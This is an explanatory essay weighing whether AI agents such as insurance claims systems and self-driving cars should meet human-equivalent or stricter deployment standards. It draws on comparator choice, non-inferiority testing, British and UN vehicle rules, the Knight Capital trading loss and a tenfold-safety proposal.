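# Should AI agents meet the same deployment standards as human workers, or stricter ones?

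## What a deployment standard is and which human it refers to

AI agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks and take actions with limited human direction. Companies now give them work that people used to do, such as handling insurance claims. Before an agent takes on such a job, someone has to decide how well it must perform. That decision sets a deployment standard, which is what the company must show the system does, or does not do, before and while people use it for real work. Most deployment standards contain an acceptance threshold, a number or test that separates acceptable from unacceptable performance, such as "at most 2 wrong decisions in 100". The phrase "as good as a human" is too vague to be an acceptance threshold because it leaves out most of what a tester would need to know.

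Insurance claims show why. Since July 2025, the German insurer Allianz has used seven agents in Australia to process small claims for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. A planner agent starts the process and a cyber agent monitors data security. Other agents check the policy's coverage, match the claim to a real weather event and look for signs of fraud, and a payout agent calculates the payment. An audit agent then summarises the file for a human employee, who decides whether to pay. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, the file reaches that employee within five minutes, while such claims could previously take four days or more. Allianz goes further in its German pet insurance, where software handled 49.7% of claims from start to finish in 2025, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*.

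Suppose the insurer now wants to take the human out of the food claims too, and its board agrees, provided the agents are as good as a human. The first difficulty is that the company's human adjusters disagree with one another. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a review of the book *Noise* by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an audit in which two of the three compared the judgments of staff at one insurance company. The median difference between the payouts that claims adjusters set for identical claims was 43%. When executives from various industries were asked how much variation they expected among experts, their median answer was 10%. An agent whose payouts differed by 40% from one adjuster's would be about as close to that adjuster as a typical colleague is. So agreement with a human is a poor test, and someone has to define a correct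 decision before anyone can count errors. In the invented examples below, a decision is wrong if a panel of senior adjusters, with the full file and plenty of time, would reverse it.

How much of the job the agent does alone also matters. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats a system as more of an agent the more complex the goals and surroundings it can handle, and the less supervision it needs. The paper also distinguishes the developer of the underlying model, the deployer, who builds and runs the system around it, and the user, who gives the system a particular goal. The deployer, which is Allianz in the claims case, usually has to show that the system meets the standard.

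### Before release, in use and after harm

A company or regulator can apply a standard before release, using test cases. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) suggests that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an agent from a closed pilot into production, much as aircraft systems must be certified before they enter service. For the food claims, this could mean running the agents on last year's closed files and counting the wrong decisions.

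Other checks apply while the system is running. Allianz compares its agents' outputs with the actual outcomes of claims, so that managers notice early if they diverge. Some American states have written similar checks into law for health insurers that use AI to review claims. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organisation KFF, cites California, where insurers must periodically assess and revise such tools for accuracy, and Texas, where the insurance commissioner may inspect them at any time.

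A court applies its standard after harm has occurred, and that standard may concern something other than the error rate. Shavit and colleagues describe the legal standard of care as the actions one would expect of a reasonable and prudent party. In the class actions that KFF describes, American patients argue that insurers used algorithms to deny their claims without assessing each person's case. The suits were still open in May 2026. In a related case, the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of denying claims in bulk with no individual review, and the settlement set up a fund for the people affected. On arguments like these, an insurer could lose in court even if its software had passed its tests before release and made fewer mistakes than its staff.

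### Which human

A system's comparator is the person, group or situation someone measures it against. A human-equivalent standard requires a system to perform at least as well as a stated human comparator. Stating the comparator is important because there are at least five candidates.

A regulator could compare an AI agent with the average worker in the job, a careful and competent worker, or an expert. British law uses the careful and competent benchmark for self-driving cars and sets it above the average driver. The regulator could also compare the agent with a worker plus the existing checks on that worker, such as a supervisor who reads a sample of decisions. Another option is to compare it with whoever would otherwise have done the job that day, if anyone would have.

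Researchers who measure AI against people differ on which people to use. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a proposal for tracking how close AI systems come to human abilities, recommends comparing them with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education.

 

That is a lower bar than any claims department would use, since most adults have never assessed a claim. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) used skilled professionals who averaged about five years of relevant experience, which is close to the careful and competent worker. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret research experiments, had at least two experts attempt every task and took the best attempt as its baseline, so perhaps no single expert reached that level across all the tasks. "Human-level" performance would mean something different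 in each of these works.

The table shows how the choice affects an agent that decides 10,000 claims and gets 200 wrong, an error rate of 2%. All the numbers are invented.

| Comparator | Error rate | Wrong decisions in 10,000 | Result for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average adjuster | 3% | 300 | Passes |
| Careful and competent adjuster | 1.8% | 180 | Narrowly fails |
| Expert adjuster | 1% | 100 | Fails |
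| Average adjuster plus a reviewer who catches half the errors | 1.5% | 150 | Fails |
| Nobody | None, because no one decides | None, but 10,000 claims wait | Depends on the cost of waiting |

The agent is the same in every row. An insurer that compares it with the average adjuster can report that the agent makes a third fewer mistakes, and a consumer group can reply that customers will see more mistakes than before, because the insurer has removed the reviewer along with the adjuster. Both claims are true. If the insurer keeps the reviewer, the fair comparison is between agent plus reviewer and adjuster plus reviewer. Rabanser and colleagues make the related point that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without a human backstop.

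The last row needs a different comparison. In *The Best Available Human Standard*, an essay on One Useful Thing, the management scholar Ethan Mollick proposes asking whether the best AI available at a given time and place would do better than the best human "actually able to help". After a big storm, Allianz's claims staff concentrated on complex claims, and claims for spoiled food had to wait. For some days, no human was available to handle those claims, so an AI's error rate has to be weighed against the delay.

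### How bad the errors are

So far every wrong decision has counted the same, but larger mistakes matter more to policyholders. Suppose an adjuster and an agent each get 200 out of 10,000 home insurance claims wrong, so both have an error rate of 2%. The adjuster's mistakes are each $40 too much or too little, and total $8,000. The agent makes 190 mistakes of that size but also wrongly refuses ten claims for houses worth $200,000 each, so its mistakes total just over $2 million.

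There is some reason to expect this pattern from agents. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes their failures as commonly heavy-tailed in severity, meaning that most do little damage and a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid 2026, partly on simulated customer service tasks involving refunds and bookings. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule breaches. Serious breaches were rare, and the newest models committed the fewest breaches overall. Neither work compares the spread of severity in agents' failures with that in human mistakes in the same job, so neither shows whether agents are worse than people in this respect.

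One remedy is to weight each error by its severity. Rabanser and colleagues assign a weight of 0.25 to a low-severity violation, 0.5 to a medium one and 1 to a high one. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations. But even a weighted average can hide the worst cases. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks scores 1 − (0.04 × 0.25) = 0.99, the same as an agent with high-severity violations in 1% of tasks, which scores 1 − (0.01 × 1). Rabanser and colleagues therefore keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in it as a hard constraint. A deployer worried about ruinous mistakes would want a separate acceptance threshold for them.

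Wrongly refusing a claim can also do more harm than wrongly paying one, since a refusal may leave a family without a roof, while a payment costs the insurer money. Lawmakers have mostly worried about refusals. *New Jersey bill targets AI-powered insurance claim denials* (Santiago, 2026) reports that the bill would forbid insurers to let AI make the final decision to deny a home, car or flood claim, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation. According to KFF, Illinois already allows only a clinical peer to deny a health claim on grounds of medical necessity. Allianz likewise sends possible rejections of food claims to experienced staff. Under such a rule, an agent can still wrongly pay a claim but cannot wrongly refuse one by itself, so the insurer can set a looser threshold for the decisions the agent still makes. Two systems with the same mix of mild and severe errors may still differ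 in harm if copies of one agent all make the same mistake at once.

### Non-inferiority

In the table, the agent narrowly failed against the careful and competent adjuster, with 2% against 1.8%. A gap that small could be luck, and even if it is real, someone might reasonably decide it is too small to matter. Drug regulators face the same problem when they compare a new medicine with an established one, and they handle it with a non-inferiority comparison. The US FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) and the European Medicines Agency's newer draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) cover this method.

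Applied to errors, the method works as follows. Before the test, the organisers fix a margin, the largest increase in the error rate that they would tolerate. They then measure the agent's error rate minus the human's and calculate a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in the sample. The agent is non-inferior if the upper end of that interval lies below the margin:

(agent's error rate − human's error rate) + 1.96 × standard error < margin

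Suppose the margin is half a percentage point, and the agent and a group of careful adjusters each decide 2,000 comparable claims. The agent gets 40 wrong (2%) and the adjusters 36 (1.8%). The difference is 0.2 points and the standard error is about 0.43 points, so the upper bound is roughly 0.2 + 0.85 = 1.05 points. The agent fails because this is above the margin. If each side instead decides 20,000 claims at the same error rates, the standard error shrinks to about 0.14 points, the upper bound falls to 0.47, and the agent passes. The smaller test did not show that the agent was worse than the margin allows, but it provided too little evidence to rule that out. Under this method, whoever wants to deploy the agent must rule it out.

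An agent that passes with this margin could still make up to about 50 more mistakes than the adjusters in every 10,000 claims. Choosing the margin therefore requires a judgment about how much extra harm is tolerable, which statistics alone cannot settle. For comparisons of safety, EMA wants the margin to rest on a clinical reason, such as an acceptable increase in risk. The agency strongly discourages setting or changing it after the results are in. It also rejects choosing an arbitrary margin merely because a trial of practical size could meet it, and it does not let a sponsor widen the margin in advance because of assumed benefits elsewhere. By the same reasoning, an insurer could not justify a generous margin by saying it expects its agent to be fast. Once it had demonstrated that speed, it could cite it when the overall benefits are weighed against the risks.

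Careless testing helps a weaker drug pass a non-inferiority trial because it makes the two drugs look alike. In a trial meant to show that one drug is better than another, it tends to hide the difference, so the drug fails. A test set full of easy claims, which any adjuster or agent would get right, would likewise help a poor agent pass. Partly for such reasons, the EMA does not automatically approve a drug whose result falls inside the margin.

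### Four positions

The disagreement over deployment standards is largely among four positions. On the human-equivalent view, an agent may do a job once it performs at least as well as a stated human comparator. A stricter standard requires it to do better than that human, by a margin or in particular respects. On a third view, an agent may perform worse than a competent human if no such human is available and people are better off with the agent than with nobody. The fourth position sets an absolute limit on the agent's probability of causing harm, regardless of how well humans do the same work.

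## The case for holding agents to the human standard

Supporters of the human-equivalent standard argue that the same mistake does the victim equal harm whether a human or an AI agent makes it. A pedestrian with a broken leg has the same injury whether a tired commuter or a computer was driving, and a family wrongly denied an insurance claim loses the same money either way. Supporters conclude that a regulator who tolerates human errors but forbids equally harmful errors by agents is protecting an occupation rather than victims.

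In *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), the legal scholar Ryan Abbott defends a principle of AI legal neutrality, under which the law should not discriminate between an AI system and a person who behave in the same way. Where the law does discriminate, employers have a reason to pick whichever it favours, even if the other does the job better. Under this principle, a company could not use software to escape duties that bind its staff, and an agency could not keep a system out merely because it is a machine.

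A stricter standard can also cause injuries by delaying deployment. Suppose human drivers seriously injure 100 people a year on the journeys that a robotaxi company wants to take over, and the company's cars would injure 80. (These numbers are invented, as are those in the later examples.) A regulator who waits three years for cars that would injure only 60 accepts 20 extra injuries a year in the meantime, or 60 in total. The wait prevents injuries later only if it leads to a safer car than the company would have built anyway. If the company would have made the same improvement over those three years with its cars on the road, the stricter standard prevents no injuries.

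Delay causes extra injuries in this calculation only because the cars start out safer than the drivers they replace. If the cars also injured 100 people a year, waiting would cause no extra injuries. If they injured 95, the same reasoning would support allowing them. The argument from delay therefore supports allowing any car that is safer than present drivers, which is a laxer rule than the one Britain has chosen.

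### Explanations and the double standard

Philosophers have debated neutrality mostly in terms of explanations, such as whether people deserve a better explanation when an algorithm refuses them a loan than when a loan officer does. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan argued against this double standard in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They reviewed evidence that human decision-making has serious transparency problems too, and held that AI does little worse and in some respects better. They suggested that people may demand more of AI because they overestimate how well humans can explain themselves.

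Zerilli and colleagues drew on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a chess computer's move can be explained by its circuits, by its program, or by treating the computer as a player that wants to win and sees a threat to its queen. Dennett called the third approach the intentional stance. People normally justify their own actions this way. A judge who refuses bail cites the risk that the defendant will flee, and isn't expected to explain the brain activity behind the decision. Zerilli and colleagues concluded that explanations of algorithmic decisions should take the same form, and that some proposals for explainable AI could set a higher standard than is necessary or helpful.

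Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defended the double standard, arguing that algorithmic decisions call for more transparency than human ones in two kinds of situation. They applied their arguments to automated transport, among other settings.

Someone might want a fuller explanation from an AI agent than from a person. If a human driver braked hard on an empty road, most people would accept the explanation that the driver mistook a shadow for a child. But if a self-driving car did the same, an engineer who has to find out whether the rest of the fleet will brake at that shadow would need to know which component failed and on what input. Nobody needs that detail about a human driver, because no other driver has the same brain.

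Even if Günther and Kasirzadeh are right, regulators can demand different explanations from agents and humans and still hold both to the same acceptance threshold. For example, a regulator can ask a manufacturer for far more evidence than it asks of a learner driver and still admit the car at the same accident rate. Likewise, the case against unequal explanations doesn't show that equal error rates are good enough. The rules for self-driving cars use a human driver as the reference for safety, but they require evidence that no human driver has to produce.

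### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Britain offers the fullest legal example of the human standard. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle may drive itself on public roads only if it passes a "self-driving test", which requires that it be designed or adapted to travel autonomously and be able to do so safely and legally. In judging whether it is safe, the transport secretary must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles. Parliament gave that statement two aims, which the Department for Transport repeats in *Automated vehicles* (2026), its consultation paper on the draft. The safety of authorised vehicles should be "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent human drivers, and British roads should be safer with the vehicles than without them.

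The test is the second of three stages. The first is type approval, in which officials check a vehicle model against technical standards. The third is supervision of vehicles in use, which includes powers to demand data and impose sanctions, and an annual report by the transport secretary on how safely the whole fleet has driven.

The wording of the safety aim goes back to the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, two public bodies that propose legal reforms. They reviewed the subject for four years and reported in January 2022, having consulted on three possible standards:

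- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- overall, safer than the average human driver

The average-driver standard is the easiest to meet, because the average includes people who drive drunk, exhausted or while reading their phones. The no-fault standard, read literally, would forbid a fleet any accident that was its own fault. Many people never cause an accident, but a large fleet would find this standard much harder to meet because it drives the equivalent of thousands of human lifetimes.

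Everyone who answered the Commissions agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which standard to use. The Commissions left the choice to the transport secretary, recommending a law that would require the minister to publish a standard. The government of the day then proposed requiring the vehicles to be as "competent and careful" as human drivers are expected to be. Of those who responded, 56% were in favour and 39% against. Only some of the opponents wanted a more ambitious standard. Others doubted that the vehicles could meet even this one or that it would reduce collisions.

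The present government asked again in 2025. The department summarised the 80 responses in a companion paper to the consultation, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026). Eleven came from safety and road user groups, nine from insurers, seven from vehicle developers and manufacturers, and none from universities or disability groups. Those who supported the careful and competent standard thought it was realistic and above the level of the average driver. Several respondents warned that a higher standard would mean longer checks before release, higher costs and fewer companies entering the market. One thought it might produce cars that other road users would find too cautious.

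### Why "equivalent to", and why no number

In June 2026 the government published its draft statement and chose "equivalent to", though the Act also allows a higher standard. The Department for Transport reasoned that a careful and competent driver is already better than an average one, so vehicles built to that level should make roads safer. It also said that nobody had offered a defined or measurable version of "higher than careful and competent", and that many of the behaviours respondents listed under it also appeared in their lists for ordinary careful driving. New international rules were about to adopt the careful driver as their benchmark, and the department argued that a stricter British rule could have meant extra requirements for manufacturers, which would slow authorisation and delay the safety benefits. It also cited the American crash record of the robotaxi company Waymo as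 a sign that current systems can outperform average drivers.

If the complaint about definitions rules out the higher standard, it should count against the lower one too. The department reported that no clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged from the responses either. A few respondents argued that none could, because case law contains no absolute standard for careless or dangerous driving. The argument from delay is stronger, though the department did not estimate how long the delay would be or how many injuries it would cause.

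Some people proposed defining a higher standard with a number, such as requiring a vehicle to cause a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers or to match the safest few per cent of them. The department refused, mainly because it could not check such a target in time. Collision figures come only after the cars have been driving, but the transport secretary has to decide before then. British trials are also too small to show whether a vehicle meets the target. If careful drivers seriously injured someone once every 10 million miles, a pilot fleet five times as dangerous would still have about a 61% chance of covering a million miles without seriously injuring anyone.

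Choosing a benchmark was also difficult. Risk varies between types of road, and local comparisons need local data, which is unreliable in some areas because police forces have had trouble recording collisions. These are good reasons not to make a numerical target a condition of entry, but weaker reasons to have no target at all, because the transport secretary must report on the fleet every year and more data will become available. The draft sets no numerical target for the period after entry either.

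The draft sets out ten principles instead of a number. Seven describe how a vehicle should drive. It should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and weather, behave predictably, and interact safely both with other road users, particularly vulnerable ones, and with the emergency services. An eighth concerns results, and is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for everyone without disproportionately increasing the risk to any group. Another keeps each vehicle within the limits its makers designed it for. The last requires designers to take account of the territory, and it comes closest to defining the comparator. Under it, data about human drivers should come from comparable places and from British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding.

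The department described driving in terms of behaviour because most respondents did so and examiners can test behaviour before release. The two British agencies that handle driving tests and vehicle approval have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use, at first to judge commercial pilot schemes. The principles do not cover explainability, which the department thinks other parts of the regulatory system can deal with better. Some respondents objected that people will not trust a car if they cannot learn why it acted as it did.

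The consultation was due to close in September 2026, and no final statement has followed. Lightwood told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) that ministers would submit the final statement for approval in 2027. The department expects the wider legal framework in the second half of that year. The trade association ITS UK backed the draft in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), but asked for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements.

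London's politicians were less satisfied. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) questioned whether safety claims from American cities would hold on London's more complex roads, and noted that the public wants more reassurance about driverless vehicles. The committee's doubts have some practical force because companies need a government permit to start passenger services in London, and the permit requires the consent of the city's transport authority. Companies hoped to start before the end of 2026, well ahead of the final statement. In mid-October the test cars still had safety drivers, according to transport writer Christian Wolmar's *London is the big test for driverless cars* (2026).

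### The UN rules

A week after the British government opened its consultation, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the international rules that the government wanted to match. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the forum held two votes on 24 June 2026. One approved UN Regulation No. 185 under a 1958 treaty whose 62 parties recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The other adopted identical rules, as a global technical regulation, under a 1998 treaty without mutual recognition. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 treaty.

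Regulation No. 185 requires, "as a general concept", that the driving system be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". To show that a system meets this standard, the manufacturer must run an audited safety management system that covers the vehicle's whole life, from development to use on the road. It must test the driving system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and show that the simulations are credible. It must also describe the operating domain, meaning the places and conditions for which the system is intended.

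The results go into a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. After release, the manufacturer must keep monitoring the vehicles and report safety problems to the authorities, and each vehicle must carry a device that stores safety-related data. Human drivers face no such requirements, so even rules built on a human benchmark contain a double standard about evidence, similar to the one Günther and Kasirzadeh defend.

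The rules don't quantify how safe a careful driver is. The law firm Sidley pointed out in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the January draft of the global technical regulation had only qualitative requirements for driving, including that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Taken literally, this requirement resembles the Law Commissions' no-fault standard and is far stricter than parity with a careful human, who occasionally causes a collision. Regulators will presumably read it together with the careful-driver standard. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) show that the drafters relied more on safety management, the safety case and later monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks.

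So each manufacturer will have to say what it means by a careful driver. Under draft guidance, summarised in the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept. They may compare the system with a model of a reference driver, with a list of careful behaviours, or with both, and officials are not to presume that one approach is better. Britain proposed wording to this effect in May 2026. Two companies could therefore satisfy the same clause with careful drivers of rather different ability, and the approval authorities would have to notice the difference.

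News reports disagree about when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave "roughly one month" from the June vote, while a UN official told the AFP news agency to expect January 2027. The treaty procedure supports the later date. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 treaty on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object. Regulation No. 185 will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties (at least 13) object. The forum is not due to vote on the guidance on the careful driver until March 2027.

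The global technical regulation has no such date. The June vote established it, but a country's manufacturers need to follow it only once that country has written it into law. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the American road safety regulator, each country is expected to start its own process for adopting the rules and must explain in writing if it cannot. Sidley thought the United States would almost certainly not adopt the text. China, by contrast, has based a national regulation on the draft and added more detailed provisions, as the treaty allows.

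### Careful drivers and real drivers

Requiring a car to match a careful driver is stricter than requiring it to match the average driver. Suppose 5% of miles are driven by people who are drunk, distracted or half asleep, and they crash ten times as often per mile as the careful drivers who make up the rest. If careful drivers have a crash rate of 1, the average is (0.95 × 1) + (0.05 × 10) = 1.45. A car that only matches the careful drivers will then crash about 31% less often than average. Britain's "equivalent" standard uses the careful driver as its benchmark, so it is one of the stricter standards when compared with actual drivers.

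This is awkward for anyone who rests the case on equal harm alone, because Britain would refuse a car with a crash rate of 1.2 even though it would prevent some injuries each year if it replaced average drivers. A good reply comes from the argument about neutral law. British law already treats people as driving carelessly if they fall below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. Human drivers often break that rule and mostly get away with it, but a manufacturer that designed cars to drive like the average motorist would be building those breaches into its product. On this reading, humans and machines must follow the same rule, and the machines end up safer because they are expected to follow it all the time.

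The same reply would work for other jobs that have a recognised rule of careful work. An insurer could hold its AI claims agents to the standard it sets for human adjusters, even if adjusters sometimes fall short of it. But someone still has to decide how good a careful worker is, and even driving regulators have not agreed on that. In its planned assessment of automated lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as someone who would qualify to start training as a driving examiner. That is a higher standard than driving sober and following the Highway Code.

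A bigger doubt is whether careful behaviour will produce safe results. The Department for Transport reasons that if vehicles behave like careful drivers, they will collectively be as safe as careful drivers, and roads will improve. This is a judgment, and the Department has no British data to test it. The inference is fairly safe for human learners, even after a short driving test, because the examiner can take a lot for granted, such as that the learner can tell a child from a plastic bag and will probably notice when something makes no sense. A machine could pass the same test without those abilities. Respondents to the call for evidence mentioned systems that may fail to detect their own errors in interpreting a scene, cameras that work badly in poor weather, and lapses caused by limited computing power. A list of careful human behaviours would not naturally cover such faults, though tests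 designed for machines could look for some of them.

Careful driving can also be dangerous. The London committee heard about vehicles that put others at risk by hesitating or manoeuvring unexpectedly. A car that stops whenever it is unsure may make no error that an examiner would mark, but the driver behind may hit it or swerve to avoid it.

The Act's second aim, safer roads overall, depends on whose journeys self-driving vehicles replace, which no test of the vehicle can reveal. Suppose self-driving taxis injure six people per 100 million passenger miles, the same rate as careful drivers. If they replace private motorists who injure nine, roads get safer. If they mainly replace professional drivers who injure five, or draw passengers from buses that injure one, roads get more dangerous, even though every taxi meets the standard. One respondent proposed comparing self-driving vehicles with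 professional drivers of similar-sized vehicles, which would partly solve this problem for taxis. The draft principles have no equivalent safeguard before release. The annual report on the fleet could reveal such a shift, but only if the transport secretary collects figures on how passengers used to travel as well as on how the cars drive.

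## The case for a stricter standard than humans face

People who want AI agents to do better than the humans they replace give five main reasons. Copies of an agent share its flaws, and an agent can act faster than anyone can intervene. One correction improves every copy, so improvement takes little effort. Bystanders did not choose the risk, and the public expects more of machines. Some of these reasons support requiring fewer errors, and others support limiting how much damage an agent can do before someone notices.

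Copies of an AI agent can all share the same fault, whereas a person's bad habit usually stays with that person. If a robotaxi company's software misjudges cyclists at dusk, every car in the fleet may do so on the same evening. That is a reason to look harder for rare faults, even if the fleet is as safe on average as human drivers.

### Speed and the Knight Capital loss

Speed can make even one faulty copy dangerous. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after its stock-trading software sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes. The software followed fixed instructions, so it was not an AI agent in the modern sense, but it acted without anyone approving each order.

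The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, later traced the error in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight's router took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until it had bought or sold enough shares. An old function in the router, Power Peg, used a counter to determine when to stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

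When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders after the customer orders had been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, it made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. A person sending one order every ten seconds without sleeping would need more than a year to send 4 million, which would give colleagues plenty of time to step in.

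Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff then saw the positions build up on a monitoring tool that could not stop the orders. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, which Knight had not connected to any automatic control. The firm ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. At that average pace, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

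A lower average error rate would not have removed this danger. The router might have passed a routine accuracy test the week before, because the fault was in code it didn't normally run. Knight needed a control that would stop the router when something went wrong.

### Trading rules before and after the loss

The main American rule against such accidents was fully in force eight months before the loss. The SEC proposed it in January 2010 and adopted it that November. Brokers had to start complying in July 2011, and the parts that the SEC postponed applied from 30 November 2011.

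The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders per second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) therefore requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange and to block any that look erroneous or would exceed a preset credit or capital limit. Brokers must also review these controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them.

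Knight had broken this rule, and in 2013 it agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first case under the rule. The SEC (2013) found that Knight lacked, among other safeguards, a check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a check would probably have exposed the fault within moments, because the router was sending out thousands of orders for each one it had received.

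The American rule is a weaker precedent than it looks for holding machines to a stricter standard. It covers every broker with direct access to the market, and the SEC was worried about human errors as well as computer malfunctions. If a trader types three extra zeros, the order is subject to the same limit as one from an algorithm.

The European Union singled out algorithmic trading only after the Knight loss. A directive of May 2014 set duties for firms that trade with algorithms, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) supplied the details. A firm must have a clear method for developing and testing a trading algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. The regulation also requires controlled deployment, a yearly self-assessment with stress tests, and a "kill" function to cancel the firm's outstanding orders. Other articles cover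 pre-trade limits on orders and real-time monitoring. A firm whose traders place every order by hand does not have to meet the testing or kill-function requirements.

Both sets of rules are meant to limit the size of an accident, and neither requires an algorithm to make fewer mistakes than a human trader. An insurer could do the same with its AI claims agents by capping the total they may pay out in an hour and giving staff a way to stop them, while accepting the same error rate it accepts from human adjusters. Caps help less with self-driving cars, because one bad decision can kill someone before any limit takes effect.

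### Cheap corrections and unwilling bystanders

For cars, the argument from cheap corrections is more relevant. In a hypothetical case, a software correction costs $2 million to develop and test and prevents 40 injuries a year across a fleet of 10,000 cars. Retraining 10,000 human drivers at $500 each would cost $5 million, and some of them would return to old habits. If it costs less for the company to improve safety than for ordinary drivers to do so, it makes sense to hold the company to a stricter standard.

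But this is mainly an argument for making companies correct faults whenever it is cheap to do so. A regulator can't use it to decide how safe the cars should be on the first day. Each further improvement will probably cost more, since the last few faults may be rare and expensive to find. Updates can also introduce new faults, as Knight's did.

Unlike passengers, pedestrians cannot choose to avoid self-driving cars. But they never agreed to meet human drivers either, so the argument for protecting bystanders is better based on who gains and who bears the risk. The company earns money from every journey, and its managers are not in the car when it crashes, whereas human drivers share some of the danger they create. It seems fair to require that the company's profits do not depend on exposing people who get nothing in return to extra risk. That would justify a rule that no group of bystanders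 may be worse off than they are among human drivers, but it would not by itself justify requiring cars to be several times safer.

### Ten times safer on average, never worse anywhere

Families for Safe Streets, an American organisation whose founders had relatives killed or seriously injured in crashes, wants both. *Families Impacted by Traffic Crashes Set the AV Safety Agenda* (2026), its June press release, announced a 75-page framework for self-driving cars. The framework centres on the Gain & Guard Rule, which a company would have to meet before full commercial deployment.

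Families for Safe Streets' *Safety First, Always* sets out the rule's two parts. "Gain" requires the cars to cut the rates of deaths, injuries and crashes at least tenfold compared with human driving. The cut is an average across every operating domain regulators have authorised them for, weighted by how much they drive in each. "Guard" forbids the cars from raising these rates in any single domain.

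Suppose a fleet drives 99% of its miles on city streets, where human drivers crash 4 times per million miles, and 1% on an icy hill road, where they crash 10 times per million miles. The human average for that mix is (0.99 × 4) + (0.01 × 10) = 4.06, so the fleet may crash at most a tenth of that, or 0.406 times per million miles. If it crashes 0.2 times per million miles on the streets and 12 times on the hill road, its average is (0.99 × 0.2) + (0.01 × 12) = 0.318. The fleet meets the Gain requirement but fails Guard, because people on the hill road would be safer with human drivers.

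Marco Conner, the organisation's policy counsel, argued for the rule in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*. More than 40,000 people died on American roads in 2023, and Conner said that using human drivers as the benchmark is like judging a seat belt by whether it works as well as no seat belt. The tenfold requirement is a minimum meant to rise over time towards cars 100 times safer than human drivers, which would bring them closer to the safety of airliners.

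Companies would reach full deployment through five stages, starting with tests in simulation, and regulators would decide when a company may advance. Companies could run supervised pilots on public roads with cars that are not yet ten times safer. The framework's example thresholds for these pilots are twice as safe and four times as safe.

Andrew Miller, who writes about transport, reviewed the proposal in *Ten Times Safer* (Changing Lanes, 2026). He discloses that he contributed to the framework and has publicly endorsed it, but his review contains some of the best criticism of the rule.

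### Why ten?

Any multiple looks somewhat arbitrary, especially a round number like ten. But Miller argues that a regulator has found the right standard if some systems can meet it and others cannot. Miller cites Waymo's record as evidence that companies can meet the tenfold standard. Over more than 220 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

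These figures only partly support the claim. A reduction of 94% makes the cars about 17 times as safe, but a reduction of 82% makes them only about 5.6 times as safe. Since the rule covers injuries in general, even the leading company appears to fall short of it. A deeper problem with Miller's test is that one company's ability to meet a standard shows that the standard is achievable, but not that the public is better off without the cars that fail it.

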